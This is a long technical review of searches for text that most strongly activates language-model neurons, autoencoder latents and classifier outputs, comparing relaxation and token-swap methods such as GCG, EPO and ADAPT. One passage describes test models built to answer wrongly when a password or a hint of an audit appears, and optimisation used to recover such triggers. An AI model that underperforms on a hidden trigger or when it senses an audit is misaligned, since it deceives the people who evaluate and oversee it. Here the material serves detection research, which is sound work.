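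The free vectors had a mean cosine of 0.24 with their closest words. This is above chance, since a random direction in 1,024 dimensions would reach only about 0.13 with the closest of 10,000 or 20,000 evenly spread words, but it was still too low for the nearest words to keep the activation. Plain softmax mixtures also failed, although they never leave the region of the words. Poerner and colleagues suggest that the best weights may be spread over many words, so taking the largest weight discards most of the mixture.

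Their paper prints seven examples, six of which are below, with activations in brackets. The misspellings come from the captions.

| Half | Target | Best caption passage | Gumbel-softmax input |
|---|---|---|---|
| visual | neuron 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.44) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.46) |
| visual | neuron 657 | fighter jet flying in formation (31.25) | propelleor phrases jetliners treetops flight (37.82) |
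| visual | neuron 1006 | goalie outfit throwing a ball (65.00) | footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat (75.30) |
| language | *umbrella* | a woman sitting under an (13.28) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.54) |
| language | *windshield* | the view through a car (10.42) | logging jeep watch through cracked (14.87) |
| language | *left* | a giraffe looks to its (10.64) | fest stares stares to their (13.22) |

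The optimised inputs for the visual half contain no function words such as *a*, *in* or *and*. Poerner and colleagues report that such words were generally rare in that half's optimised inputs, and conclude that it seems to ignore them. The optimised inputs for the language half sometimes end in words that lead grammatically to the target, as in "under an [umbrella]" and "to their [left]". They take this as a sign that the language half has learned some syntax.

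Corpus search could not have produced the finding about the visual half, because five consecutive words of a caption nearly always include a function word. However, an optimum with five positions has room only for the five most useful words. If *in* raised the activation slightly and *jetliners* a lot, *in* could be missing from the optimum despite having an effect. The result is good evidence that function words matter less than content words in the visual half, but it doesn't show that function words have no effect.

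The evidence for syntax is weaker. In all four language examples, the last word or two could come just before the target, while the earlier words are mostly only loosely related to it. A network that had only learned which short phrases precede *umbrella* would produce the same pattern. The evidence would be stronger if the optima contained agreement between distant words, or if the activation fell sharply when the same words were reordered.

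The seventh example is the output neuron for *race*, whose optimised input mixed horse riding with motorcycles. Poerner and colleagues give it as a case of one neuron responding to several concepts. This is plausible but unsurprising, since the neuron predicts a word that people use about both sports. The input's last word, *they*, also fits, because "they race" is ordinary English. It would be more revealing to find two unrelated themes in a hidden neuron that does not stand for a particular word.

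The paper gives no count of function words across the 160 neurons. The noise makes the search partly random, so a second run might produce different words, but the paper prints only one optimised input per neuron. It measures activation gains on all the neurons tested, but supports its linguistic claims with only seven selected examples.

### Why the search failed on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler tried the relaxation on BERT in 2020, with much less success. Each run started from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, so its final activation should have been at least as high as its starting one, but many runs ended lower. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence turned into gibberish.

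To find the cause, they let the search change a single word and also tried every vocabulary item in that position. For one neuron the best word was *hands*, but its weight was very low during cooling and did not recover. The search ended with a choice between the word pieces *##pile*, *##gas* and *##gles*, none of which activated the neuron strongly.

The gradient of a softmax mixture helps to explain this. If $G$ is the gradient of the activation at the current mixture $e$, the gradient for word $v$'s score is

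$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v} = \frac{p_v}{\tau}\; G \cdot (m_v - e).$$

The factor $p_v$ means that a word with almost no weight receives almost no gradient, so under plain gradient ascent it cannot easily return, even if it would now be the best choice. Optimisers such as Adam weaken this effect by rescaling the steps. The noise in the Gumbel-softmax also helps, because it sometimes raises a low-weight word above the others. Bäuerle and Wexler's description of their method includes the softmax and the temperature but no noise. If their program also left out the noise, lowering the temperature would have favoured whichever words were already leading.

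The other factor, $G \cdot (m_v - e)$, estimates how useful a word is from the slope at the mixture, which may be far from the word itself. Suppose a unit responds only when two properties occur together, with $f(e) = \min(e_1, e_2)$, and the vocabulary has three words:

| Input | Vector | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| word A | (1, 0) | 0 |
| word B | (0, 1) | 0 |
| word C | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| half A, half B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

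C is the only word that activates the unit on its own, but an equal mixture of A and B activates it more. A search at high temperature therefore moves all the weight from C to A and B. When the temperature falls, the search settles on either A or B, and the activation drops to zero. The three word pieces may have displaced *hands* in this way, by activating the unit together but not individually.

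Bäuerle and Wexler found a different problem with a neuron that responded strongly to *for*. None of the words closest to *for* in embedding space was among the thirty that activated the neuron most. If the activation is high only very near one word, the slope elsewhere doesn't help find that word. Optimising free vectors would have the same problem. Trying every word solves this problem, but only for a single position.

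The relaxation is thus most reliable when a word has a similar effect in a blend and alone. This is true of linear units and may be roughly true of Imaginet's output neurons. It is less likely to be true of a hidden neuron in BERT, because several layers between the neuron and the input combine features non-linearly.

Later work has made the search more robust. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) used softmax mixtures to recover the text that produced a given output. Its program pulls all scores slightly towards zero at every step, so that no word's weight stays negligible for long. If the search gets stuck, the program restarts from random scores. It also tests the highest-scoring real tokens at each step instead of waiting for the temperature to fall. In a small model trained on children's stories, it recovered 98.5% of random five-token inputs exactly, but only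 13.6% of ten-token inputs. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the rate for ten-token inputs was 0.2%.

### Reconstructing a whole layer

Bäuerle and Wexler had better results, especially for early layers, when they tried to reproduce known activations. They ran a sentence through BERT and stored the activations of an entire layer. Then they started from a random sentence of the same length and changed its words to bring the layer's activations as close as possible to the stored ones.

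One reason is that the reconstruction target contains far more information. For a ten-token sentence, a BERT layer produces 7,680 numbers, 768 at each position, whereas maximising a neuron uses one. Skapars and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied how much of the output their search could use. It recovered 1.6% of inputs of up to three tokens from the single highest output score for the next token, 54.7% from the 25 highest scores and 99.9% from all 50,257. This is partly because many texts fit a single number equally well, which would not matter in a search for any strongly activating input. Reconstruction is also certain to have a solution made of real words, while the input that maximises an activation may not consist of real words.

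In some layers, the search replaced words with near-synonyms: *duties* became *interests*, *include* became *reflect*, and *sites* became *venues*. In fairly early layers, it replaced commas and words such as *for* and *and* with seemingly random tokens. It recovered a few words correctly from every layer. Bäuerle and Wexler suggest that BERT moves from exact wording to more general concepts, and that it relies less on connecting words.

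Newer results make the second suggestion doubtful. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different texts almost always produce different internal states in GPT-style transformers, so the states still determine every word. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered ten-token web texts from the last layer of GPT-2. They optimised a free vector for each token in turn and tested real tokens near it. Testing up to 2,000 candidates per position, their method recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly. This rose to 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many steps.

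Most of the errors were common function words, as in BERT, while content words came back almost perfectly. The information about function words was clearly present, since the wider search found nearly all of them. Słowikowski and Majewski point out that these words lie in crowded parts of the embedding space, where the search easily ends on a neighbour. Common words are also closest together in BERT's embedding matrix. BERT is a different kind of transformer, so the proof does not carry over directly, but *for* and *and* may be missing more because they are hard to find than because they matter little to the model.

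The near-synonyms could also result from a search that stopped slightly short of its target. *Sites* and *venues* occur in similar contexts and should have similar embeddings, so such a search could return one for the other even if the layer distinguishes them. Comparing the layer's activations for the original sentence, the synonym version and a version with an unrelated word would show whether the layer treats the two words as nearly equivalent.

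Bäuerle and Wexler also changed the stored activations before reconstructing the sentence. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of *he* and *she*, and shifted a pronoun's activations from one towards the other. In one example from the fourth layer, *her* elsewhere in the sentence became *his*, although they had not changed the activations for *her*. They did not find that *baseball* changed to something more stereotypically female. They describe the results as neither fully reproducible nor predictable, so these examples are better used to form hypotheses about bias than to measure it.

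### Should the search be limited to words?

Baeumel and colleagues object that the Gumbel-softmax imposes the strongest possible constraint on the input. The method cannot find a neuron's optimum if it lies between words or outside the region they span. They consider word-level interpretations unfaithful because single words activated neurons only a small fraction as much as free vectors did.

A classifier in use only receives rows of the embedding matrix, so activations that no text can produce don't affect its decisions, however large they are. Baeumel and colleagues also compared free vectors with single words, and a full sentence might activate a BERT neuron much more strongly than any one word. They mention that optimised free vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit a part of the space from which we can learn little about the model's normal behaviour. In their first experiments,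 penalties that pull the vectors towards real words made the results more similar to words.

Limiting the search to words is reasonable for questions about language, and only words can be read. However, the final words may explain little of what the search found. One way to measure this is to record the activations for both the mixture and its top-weighted words at every step, as Bäuerle and Wexler did. A large gap at the start is normal, but if the activation drops sharply as the temperature falls, the final words are a poor summary of the optimum.

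The gap may be smaller in some newer models. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports that large language models given mixtures of words while reasoning mostly follow the word with the largest weight. But those mixtures come from the models' own predictions, and gradient ascent may find mixtures that behave differently.

### Mixtures in work from 2025 and 2026

*ContextBench* (2025) describes Gumbel-softmax as an early technique with partial success on smaller language models. More recent searches for activating text mostly swap whole tokens, but mixtures are still useful for related tasks. In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, Schulz and Fallows (2025) used them to find a name for a feature instead of an input that activates it. They inserted a softmax mixture over Llama 3's vocabulary into a question about whether a given word in a sentence is an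 example of the concept. Gradient descent then adjusted the mixture until the model's answers matched the places where the feature was active. A penalty on the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, pushed the search towards a single token.

The search found "animal" for a feature active on animals, "number" for one active on digits and number words, and "mamm" for one active on mammals. When the training sentences contained few animals other than mammals, the search also returned "animal" for the mammal feature, because the data barely distinguished the two labels. For a palindrome feature it returned "a", since the model couldn't recognise palindromes even with the right label. These features were synthetic, with activations of exactly 0 or 1, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would label the features of a trained network.

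*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports a less favourable result. The researchers instructed the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They tried to recover the instruction from 10,000 of these continuations by searching for the prompt that made the numbers most probable. They ran two mixture methods 20 times each, and neither ever named the animal. The Gumbel-softmax method (GBDA) lowered the loss from 0.523 with an empty prompt to 0.452, which is 63% of the improvement from the original instruction (0.410), but the text it found reads as noise. Adding a fluency penalty made the text more natural but raised the loss to 0.558, higher than with an empty prompt.

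In the method that worked, Hu and colleagues replaced the instruction with 128 free vectors and optimised them. They then asked the same model to repeat its instructions, and kept the sentences that best predicted the numbers. This named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, with a loss of 0.437. The result was readable even though the search left the region of the words, because the model could put the vectors into words and the loss provided a check on its answer. A classifier that outputs only "positive" or "negative" cannot describe its own input this way.

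## Searching over whole tokens with embedding gradients

Free vectors and mixtures of words both have to be converted to text at the end, which can remove much of the activation. Most searches for activating text since 2024 avoid this loss by keeping a real token at every position throughout the search. They replace one token at a time and use the embedding gradient only to decide which replacements to try.

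### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose position $i$ holds token $a$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the target unit's activation with respect to the vector at that position. The first-order estimate of the effect of replacing $a$ with $b$ is

$$f(\text{text with } b) - f(\text{text with } a) \approx g_i \cdot (m_b - m_a).$$

The estimate uses the slope at $a$ and assumes that the activation keeps changing at that rate all the way to $b$. Since $g_i \cdot m_a$ is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on $g_i \cdot m_b$, which the single product $Mg_i$ gives for the whole vocabulary. *AutoPrompt* (2020) uses this ranking to choose words that help a language model classify text, and reports that it takes roughly one forward and one backward pass. Gemma 2, a family of Google language models, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a ten-token text has about 2.6 million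 possible single-token swaps, and one backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of all of them.

The same formula can show which tokens produced a model's output. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to reward models, which rate a piece of text with a single number. The formula estimates how much replacing any one token with a placeholder would change the rating, without running the model once per token.

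The estimate is exact for a linear unit. A non-linear example is $f(e) = 2e_1 - e_1^2 + e_2$, which rises with $e_1$ until $e_1 = 1$ and then falls. Suppose the current word is *table*, with the vector $(-0.4, 0.3)$ from the earlier toy vocabulary, and we add a fourth word, *chair*, at $(-0.3, 0.2)$. The gradient at *table* is $(2.8, 1)$.

| Replacement | Distance from *table* | Estimated change | Actual change |
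|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| superb | 1.08 | 3.12 | 2.31 |
| great | 2.22 | 6.46 | 1.62 |

The estimate is almost right for *chair*, but that swap gains very little. The estimate also ranks *great* well above *superb*, but *superb* is the better replacement. In this example the error is the square of the change in the first number (0.01, 0.81 and 4.84), so it grows much faster than the distance.

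*DataDignity* (2026) derives a similar estimate for moving a model's hidden states a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards another vector. The error is of order $\alpha^2$, so the ranking is accurate only when $\alpha$ is small. A token swap always has $\alpha = 1$, and it usually moves the input by more than the length of either vector because most token vectors are nearly at right angles to each other.

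The estimate can also be too low. When an inactive unit passes no gradient back, the estimate is zero for every swap, including swaps that would activate the unit.

For these reasons, the program uses the estimate only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on some of them and keeps the best, so a poor estimate can waste a run but cannot produce a false activation. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021) uses gradients in a similar way to propose changes when sampling from discrete data, and reports that this can make sampling orders of magnitude more efficient.

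### Adding a fluency penalty

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, applied this kind of search to neurons inside a large language model, after the attempts with mixtures of words on BERT had failed. Their model was Pythia-12B, an openly available language model with 12 billion parameters. Swaps chosen only to raise the activation tend to produce gibberish, so they maximised

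$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,C(t), \qquad C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $t$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens and $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. $C$ is the prompt's mean cross-entropy, and it is high for improbable text. Raising it by 1 makes the tokens about 2.7 times less probable on average. With $\lambda = 1$, such a change improves the objective only if the activation rises by more than 1.

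Twelve-token passages from the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on, have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as resembling ordinary text.

The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the neuron, so the search maintains eight prompts, each with its own $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. It starts from random tokens and repeats four steps:

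1. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole objective and shortlist the 512 tokens with the highest estimates at each position.
2. Create 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token at random with a shortlisted one.
3. Run all 256 variants through the model to measure their actual activation and cross-entropy.
4. For each of the eight values of $\lambda$, keep the variant with the highest objective.

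A run of 300 rounds tests 76,800 variants and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Every 30 rounds, the program discards all the prompts but one, because the search often gets stuck where no single swap helps. Words made of two tokens often cause this, because changing either token alone makes the text much less fluent, even if changing both would improve it.

The result is a series of prompts ranging from readable to unreadable. For one neuron in layer 12, the most fluent prompt ended in "has not escaped entirely un" and produced an activation of 4.61. The least fluent ended in "hardware not escaped entirely un" and produced an activation of 6.78. The last few tokens hardly changed, which suggests that they account for most of the activation.

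### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 most closely, running the search 60 times from different random prompts. The best activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Nearly all the prompts with activations above 5 contained a phrase for introducing examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations below 5. A researcher who ran the search once and got 2.4 could easily have misjudged the neuron.

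Some of the published prompts ended as follows:

| End of prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Exsample | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| for EX'd example | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| ejemplo | 9.66 | 7.64 |

The neuron also responded to "exmaple". The misspellings and the Spanish word suggest that the neuron detects the idea of giving an example and not one particular string of letters. A corpus search would need a very large collection to find such rare spellings among the top passages. Thompson and colleagues compared the optimised prompts with the 64 highest-scoring passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the prompts activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 units more than the passages did.

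They also conclude from prompts such as "ie example, if" that the neuron responds to several phrases, and that stacking them raises its activation. The published prompts don't establish this, because the rest of the text also affects the activation. Two prompts end in "so for example", yet their activations differ by 2.8, which is more than most of the differences between stacked and unstacked phrases. A fairer test would add "ie" to a prompt and leave everything else unchanged.

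A high activation does not guarantee a clear interpretation. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 responded to *depending*, to words such as *modules* and *subsystem*, and to list numbers such as "1:". The optimised prompts activated it more strongly than the best corpus passage (4.6), but Thompson and colleagues could not find a common theme.

They also compared the search with a scan of 100 million tokens of corpus text, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. With no limit on cross-entropy, the search found the highest activations. When they counted only prompts with cross-entropy below 6, the best corpus passages produced slightly higher activations. For these directions, the search's advantage came from text that a corpus is unlikely to contain.

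### Searching for what activates a latent

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so later studies have mostly used sparse-autoencoder latents as targets. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct the activations of one layer from a large set of directions, using only a few of them for each input. Each direction, called a latent, ideally represents one feature.

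*Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) adapted the search to latents in GPT-2 Small and the first Gemma 2B model. For a GPT-2 latent that seemed to respond to text about legalising drugs, the first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more than any passage in a corpus of three million tokens. The search maximised the dot product between the layer's activations and the latent's direction, to provide a gradient even when the latent was inactive.

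The optimised prompts sometimes changed how Shabalin and colleagues interpreted a latent. They had labelled one Gemma latent as responding to prohibitions, but its optimised prompts were mostly about meetings. The fluency penalty also favoured odd fragments such as "increa" and "maneu", whatever the target, because Gemma assigned them high probabilities at the start of a text. They solved this by starting every prompt with the usual opening of a chat.

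*ContextBench* compared several searches on 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B, chosen to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages. The current version has 205 latents, including some from a Llama model, but the detailed results below are for the 102 from Gemma.

The comparison included plain gradient-guided swaps, known as GCG, and Thompson and colleagues' method, EPO. It also included two new versions of EPO. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, writes variations on the current prompts every 50 rounds. In EPO-Inpainting, another language model rewrites part of each prompt every 15 rounds but leaves the most activating tokens unchanged. As a baseline, GPT-4o wrote prompts from a description of the latent and its top corpus passages. The table covers only text with a cross-entropy between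 3 and 9, and activations are relative to a published corpus maximum for each latent:

| Method | Mean activation | Latents where it beats the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 17% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 96% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |

EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60% of the latents and lost on 37%. A few latents with very low reference values may inflate the mean activations. One corpus passage has a relative activation of 35.38, which should be impossible if the published maximum were the true maximum. The win rates avoid this problem because they compare methods on the same latent.

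The upper limit of 9 is also generous. On Thompson and colleagues' scale, it is almost five standard deviations above ordinary text, although the two studies used different models to measure cross-entropy. *ContextBench* acknowledges that cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of fluency, since repetitive text and generic sentences also score well.

The top corpus passages for one latent misleadingly suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the search found prompts mentioning famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. Another latent mostly responded to the number 1, but its published description misled GPT-4o, which worked from it. The EPO-based searches found prompts that activated this latent strongly.

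### ADAPT and a larger comparison

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested four methods on 486 latents, 81 from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They divided each optimised prompt's activation by that of the strongest known corpus passage, so a ratio above 1 means that the prompt activated the latent more strongly than any known passage did. They also ranked each prompt against the latent's top 15 passages.

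The ADAPT method begins with a beam search, which builds prompts one token at a time from the model's own predictions and keeps those that produce the highest activation. It searches with three separate groups of prompts so that variants of one early success don't replace all the others. ADAPT then improves the prompts by swapping tokens, choosing some replacements with gradients and others from the model's predictions. A penalty for low fluency grows stronger towards the end. The optimised prompts are about ten tokens long.

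ADAPT produced a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST, a beam search without gradients, on 84.0%. GCG did best of the three older methods in the early layers, but BEAST overtook it in the last ones. GCG and BEAST often failed on different latents, which explains why combining them helped. Part of ADAPT's advantage over GCG may come from the extra candidates that its beam search tests before the swaps begin.

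The older methods rank differently in the two comparisons. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the latents in *ContextBench*, but GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in Cardoso and colleagues' experiments. This is probably mainly because *ContextBench* excluded text outside its cross-entropy range, which removed most of GCG's output, while Cardoso and colleagues also counted unreadable prompts. In their tests, GCG also had six independent prompts, while EPO's prompts tended to become minor variations on one another.

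GCG's results depend heavily on the starting prompt. In a separate test on 50 mostly difficult latents, Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from a prompt written by a language model and three times from random tokens. Even from the same start, the median gap between the best and worst results was 20% of the corpus maximum. Starting from the written prompt led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62% of the comparisons. A single optimised prompt is therefore a poor basis for deciding what a latent represents.

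The method can also target two latents at once. Cardoso and colleagues combined a latent that responds to Marvel films with one that responds to magnets, and the search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet". Combining latents did not work for every pair, because some latents require different tokens at the same position.

### How useful is the gradient?

Cardoso and colleagues revisited earlier GCG searches on 50 latents to measure how good the swap estimate was. At each step, they tested 64 of the 1,024 swaps with the best gradient estimates, plus 64 swaps drawn from the model's own predictions. They recorded the gradient rank of every swap that raised the activation.

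Among the gradient-guided swaps, rank had almost no relation to how often a swap helped, but the highest-ranked swaps supplied a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Both can be true if most successful swaps help a little whatever their rank, while the rare large gains come mostly from the top-ranked ones. The search benefits from those rare gains because it keeps only the best candidate in each round.

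The flat pattern also covers a narrow part of the ranking, only the top 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary if the list of 1,024 refers to one position. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens did help more often. The gradient is therefore more useful for narrowing the vocabulary than for ordering the shortlist.

Many of the successful swaps the model suggested had very poor gradient ranks, and these swaps mostly involved punctuation and formatting tokens. This may be because common tokens share a direction in embedding space. If the gradient points away from that direction, the estimates for all of them fall together. Removing the direction from the gradient before ranking the tokens would test this.

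### Do fluency penalties make prompts easier to interpret?

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty improves optimisation and makes interpretation easier. Adding a constant penalty to GCG lowered the activations it reached on the difficult latents, and stronger penalties lowered them more. This is evidence that the penalty doesn't help the search avoid dead ends, at least when it applies from the start.

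Three raters scored how interpretable the prompts from GCG, GCG with a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, and ADAPT were for 60 latents. A score of 1 meant no recognisable pattern, and 5 meant an obvious pattern that matched the corpus passages. The raters agreed moderately well (Krippendorff's $\alpha$ of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For GCG without a penalty, activation correlated with the ratings at $r = 0.645$, so it accounts for about 42% of their variation. Most prompts that activated a latent more strongly than the corpus passages did were easy to interpret. The penalty did not significantly improve the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's.

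The raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top corpus passages before they scored the prompts. They therefore judged how well each prompt fit a known pattern, which is easier than working out the pattern from the prompt alone. One rater was also an author of the study, and the authors wrote the explanations. Ten of the latents were added because the search had beaten the corpus on them, which may also make the correlation somewhat high.

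The ratings cover only one penalty strength. The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the activations, which are typically much higher in later layers. If swapping a token raises the activation by 20 and the cross-entropy by 2, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ offsets only a tenth of the gain. Adjusting the penalty to each latent might improve the ratings, but Cardoso and colleagues' results don't support the assumption that more fluent prompts are easier to interpret.

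### Applying the search to classifiers

The swap estimate needs only an embedding matrix and a gradient, so it works for any neural text classifier. Ranking the vocabulary at each position is enough for a single convolutional filter, so the estimate is more useful for class outputs and deeper neurons, where the effect of one word depends on the others. Words outside the windows that max-pooling selects have a gradient of zero, so the search should also try some random swaps.

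*AutoPrompt* comes closest to testing this kind of search on class outputs. It adds the same few tokens to every input and swaps them for others that make the correct label more probable across many examples. However, its aim was to make a language model perform a task, not to find out what an existing classifier responds to.

Searches that target a model's output often find shortcuts, such as including the target word in the prompt. Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that maximised the score of "dog" as the next token, minus the score of the strongest alternative. They had to reject prompts containing "dog" because the search often just repeated the word. In *ContextBench*, the task was to rewrite part of a short story so that the model predicted a different next word. EPO inserted the desired word in 8 of 20 stories that the researchers inspected. For a sentiment classifier, the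 equivalent would be an input that repeats *superb*. Banning the most obvious words could reveal less familiar ones that affect the score.

Output scores may also be harder to optimise than internal directions. *ContextBench* includes models trained to answer science questions incorrectly when the text contains a password. By maximising the scores of wrong answers, EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases, but it never recovered a password of two or three tokens. The same approach also failed on a model that gave wrong answers when the text suggested an audit. The researchers then used labelled examples to find an internal direction that distinguished such texts. When EPO targeted that direction, the optimised prompts triggered wrong answers almost every time. Finding the direction requires knowing the trigger in advance, so this method does not help discover an unknown one.

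*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) applies a fluent search to internal directions to find readable prompts that steer a language model away from unwanted behaviour. It reports significant improvements for sycophancy and for a preference for short-term rewards.

A fluency penalty is harder to add to a classifier because classifiers usually do not estimate how probable a text is. A separate language model can provide this estimate, but Thompson and colleagues note that it must use the same tokens as the classifier for its gradient to guide the swaps. Kim's classifier, for example, uses a whole-word vocabulary that few language models share. A researcher could instead leave fluency out of the gradient and use any language model to score the finished variants. ADAPT's beam search also relies on next-token predictions, so using it with a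 classifier would require a second model too.

Thompson, Shabalin, Cardoso and their colleagues used text-generating models for all their experiments on neurons and latents, so it is unknown whether ADAPT's advantage, or the link between activation and human ratings, would hold for the hidden neurons of a trained classifier. Small classifiers would at least allow an exact test of the gradient ranking. With a 20,000-word vocabulary, a ten-word text has about 200,000 possible single-word swaps, few enough to run every one and compare its actual effect with the gradient's estimate.

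## Testing whether an optimised input says anything about the model

Finding the true optimum is not enough to tell us what it means. If it is a vector that matches no word, it may show exactly what the unit detects, or it may reflect an accident of training. A sceptic could add that the question hardly matters, because no typed text would give the classifier that vector.

### What an off-word optimum might mean

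Baeumel and colleagues call their unregularised vectors "maximally faithful interpretations" of BERT's neurons. The unconstrained optimum depends only on the model's weights, whereas a corpus, a vocabulary or a fluency penalty would also influence the result. Restricting the input to single words also loses most of the activation, as the 33-fold gap in BERT shows. If a neuron encodes something that no word names, a method that returns only words cannot reveal it.

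This argument's weak point is that it measures faithfulness by activation. An input that exploits a quirk in the weights also produces a high activation, so activation alone can't show whether the search has found a faithful input or a quirk. *Feature Visualization* compares images optimised without constraints to optical illusions and links them to adversarial inputs. Baeumel and colleagues share this worry about their own vectors. *Feature Visualization* adds that a long search usually brings out some of what the neuron really detects.

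A small calculation shows how such quirks can arise in text models. Suppose that all word vectors lie in a subspace $S$, and split a first-layer unit's weights into a part inside $S$ and a part at right angles to it, $w = w_S + w_\perp$. For any word vector $m$,

$$w \cdot m = w_S \cdot m,$$

so $w_\perp$ has no effect on any text. Training doesn't change it either, because the gradient for $w$ is a weighted sum of word vectors and therefore also lies in $S$. Unless something else shrinks $w_\perp$, it keeps the random values it had before training. But the optimised vector points along the whole of $w$. If $w_S$ has length 3 and $w_\perp$ has length 4, the free optimum activates the unit 5/3 times as strongly as the best vector in $S$ does, and 64% of its squared length (16/25) is left over from the random starting weights.

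Real vocabularies usually vary at least a little in every direction, so the split is not this clean. But they vary much less in some directions than in others, and training changes the weights only slowly along the directions with little variation. An off-word optimum can therefore reflect both what the unit learned and what remains of its initial weights. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, would remove some of that remainder.

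The practical alternative is to count only inputs that can occur and to use real text as the reference. A company that wants to know which reviews its classifier will mislabel doesn't need to know about vectors that fall between word embeddings. But inputs that can occur include far more than the text in any corpus. A hostile user can type any sequence of tokens, and the misspellings that activated the "example" neuron in Pythia were rare but possible inputs.

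This position is right about the final test, but it isn't a reason to avoid searching outside the vocabulary, because an optimum that matches no word's embedding is still evidence about a unit's weights. A claim that the unit detects something in language, such as praise or negation, is a prediction about text, and only tests on text can confirm it.

### How models respond to unusual inputs

An optimised input can consist entirely of real tokens and still not resemble ordinary text. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) looked for token sequences that a model continues in much the same way as a given natural prompt. They used 17 openly available models of up to 3 billion parameters, plus a small one they trained on children's stories with a whole-word vocabulary. In the story model, the substitute for "Tom was nice and they played together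 in the grass." began with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw".

Most tokens in the optimised prompts were rarer in the training data than those in the natural prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may be under-trained on rare tokens, which could give the search a stronger signal. They don't test this, but it fits the calculation above, since training has few chances to correct a model's response to rare tokens.

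They also removed each token in turn and measured how much the model's continuations changed. One token usually mattered far more than the others. This token was often a punctuation mark, and when it wasn't, it was most often a noun. Natural prompts showed the same pattern, so it reflects how these models use text in general.

The removal scores also show how easily a reader can pick out the wrong word. Removing "Tom" changed the continuations by 7.65 on their scale for the natural prompt, but by at most 0.74 for the optimised prompt. Removing the optimised prompt's final full stop changed them by 16.23. A reader would probably take the shared name as the link between the two prompts.

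A simple classifier trained on the models' activations could tell optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, even from a few of the activations at the last token. It did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from randomly generated ones, which suggests that optimised prompts differ from natural text in more than being unusual. Setting the most distinctive activations to zero affected optimised and natural prompts about equally in most layers. These activations therefore work well for detecting optimised prompts, but they probably aren't a separate mechanism through which the prompts work.

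Melamed and colleagues also converted the state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for the two prompts in a pair were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. The early agreement may mean little, because the comparison uses the last token, which is usually punctuation in both prompts. The divergence matters more for interpretation, because it shows that an input can produce the expected output through intermediate states that differ from those of natural text. An input optimised for a class output is therefore a poor guide to which hidden units the classifier uses on real sentences.

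In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave six language models vectors on the straight line between two word embeddings. As they moved the noun in "Are apples red?" from *apples* towards *bananas*, the answer changed smoothly from yes to no. The models treated every point on the line as a fruit. When asked for the fruit's most common colour, several models answered "green" near the middle of the line but not at either end.

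Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that apples and bananas can both be green, so a blend weakens the evidence for red and for yellow but keeps what the two have in common.

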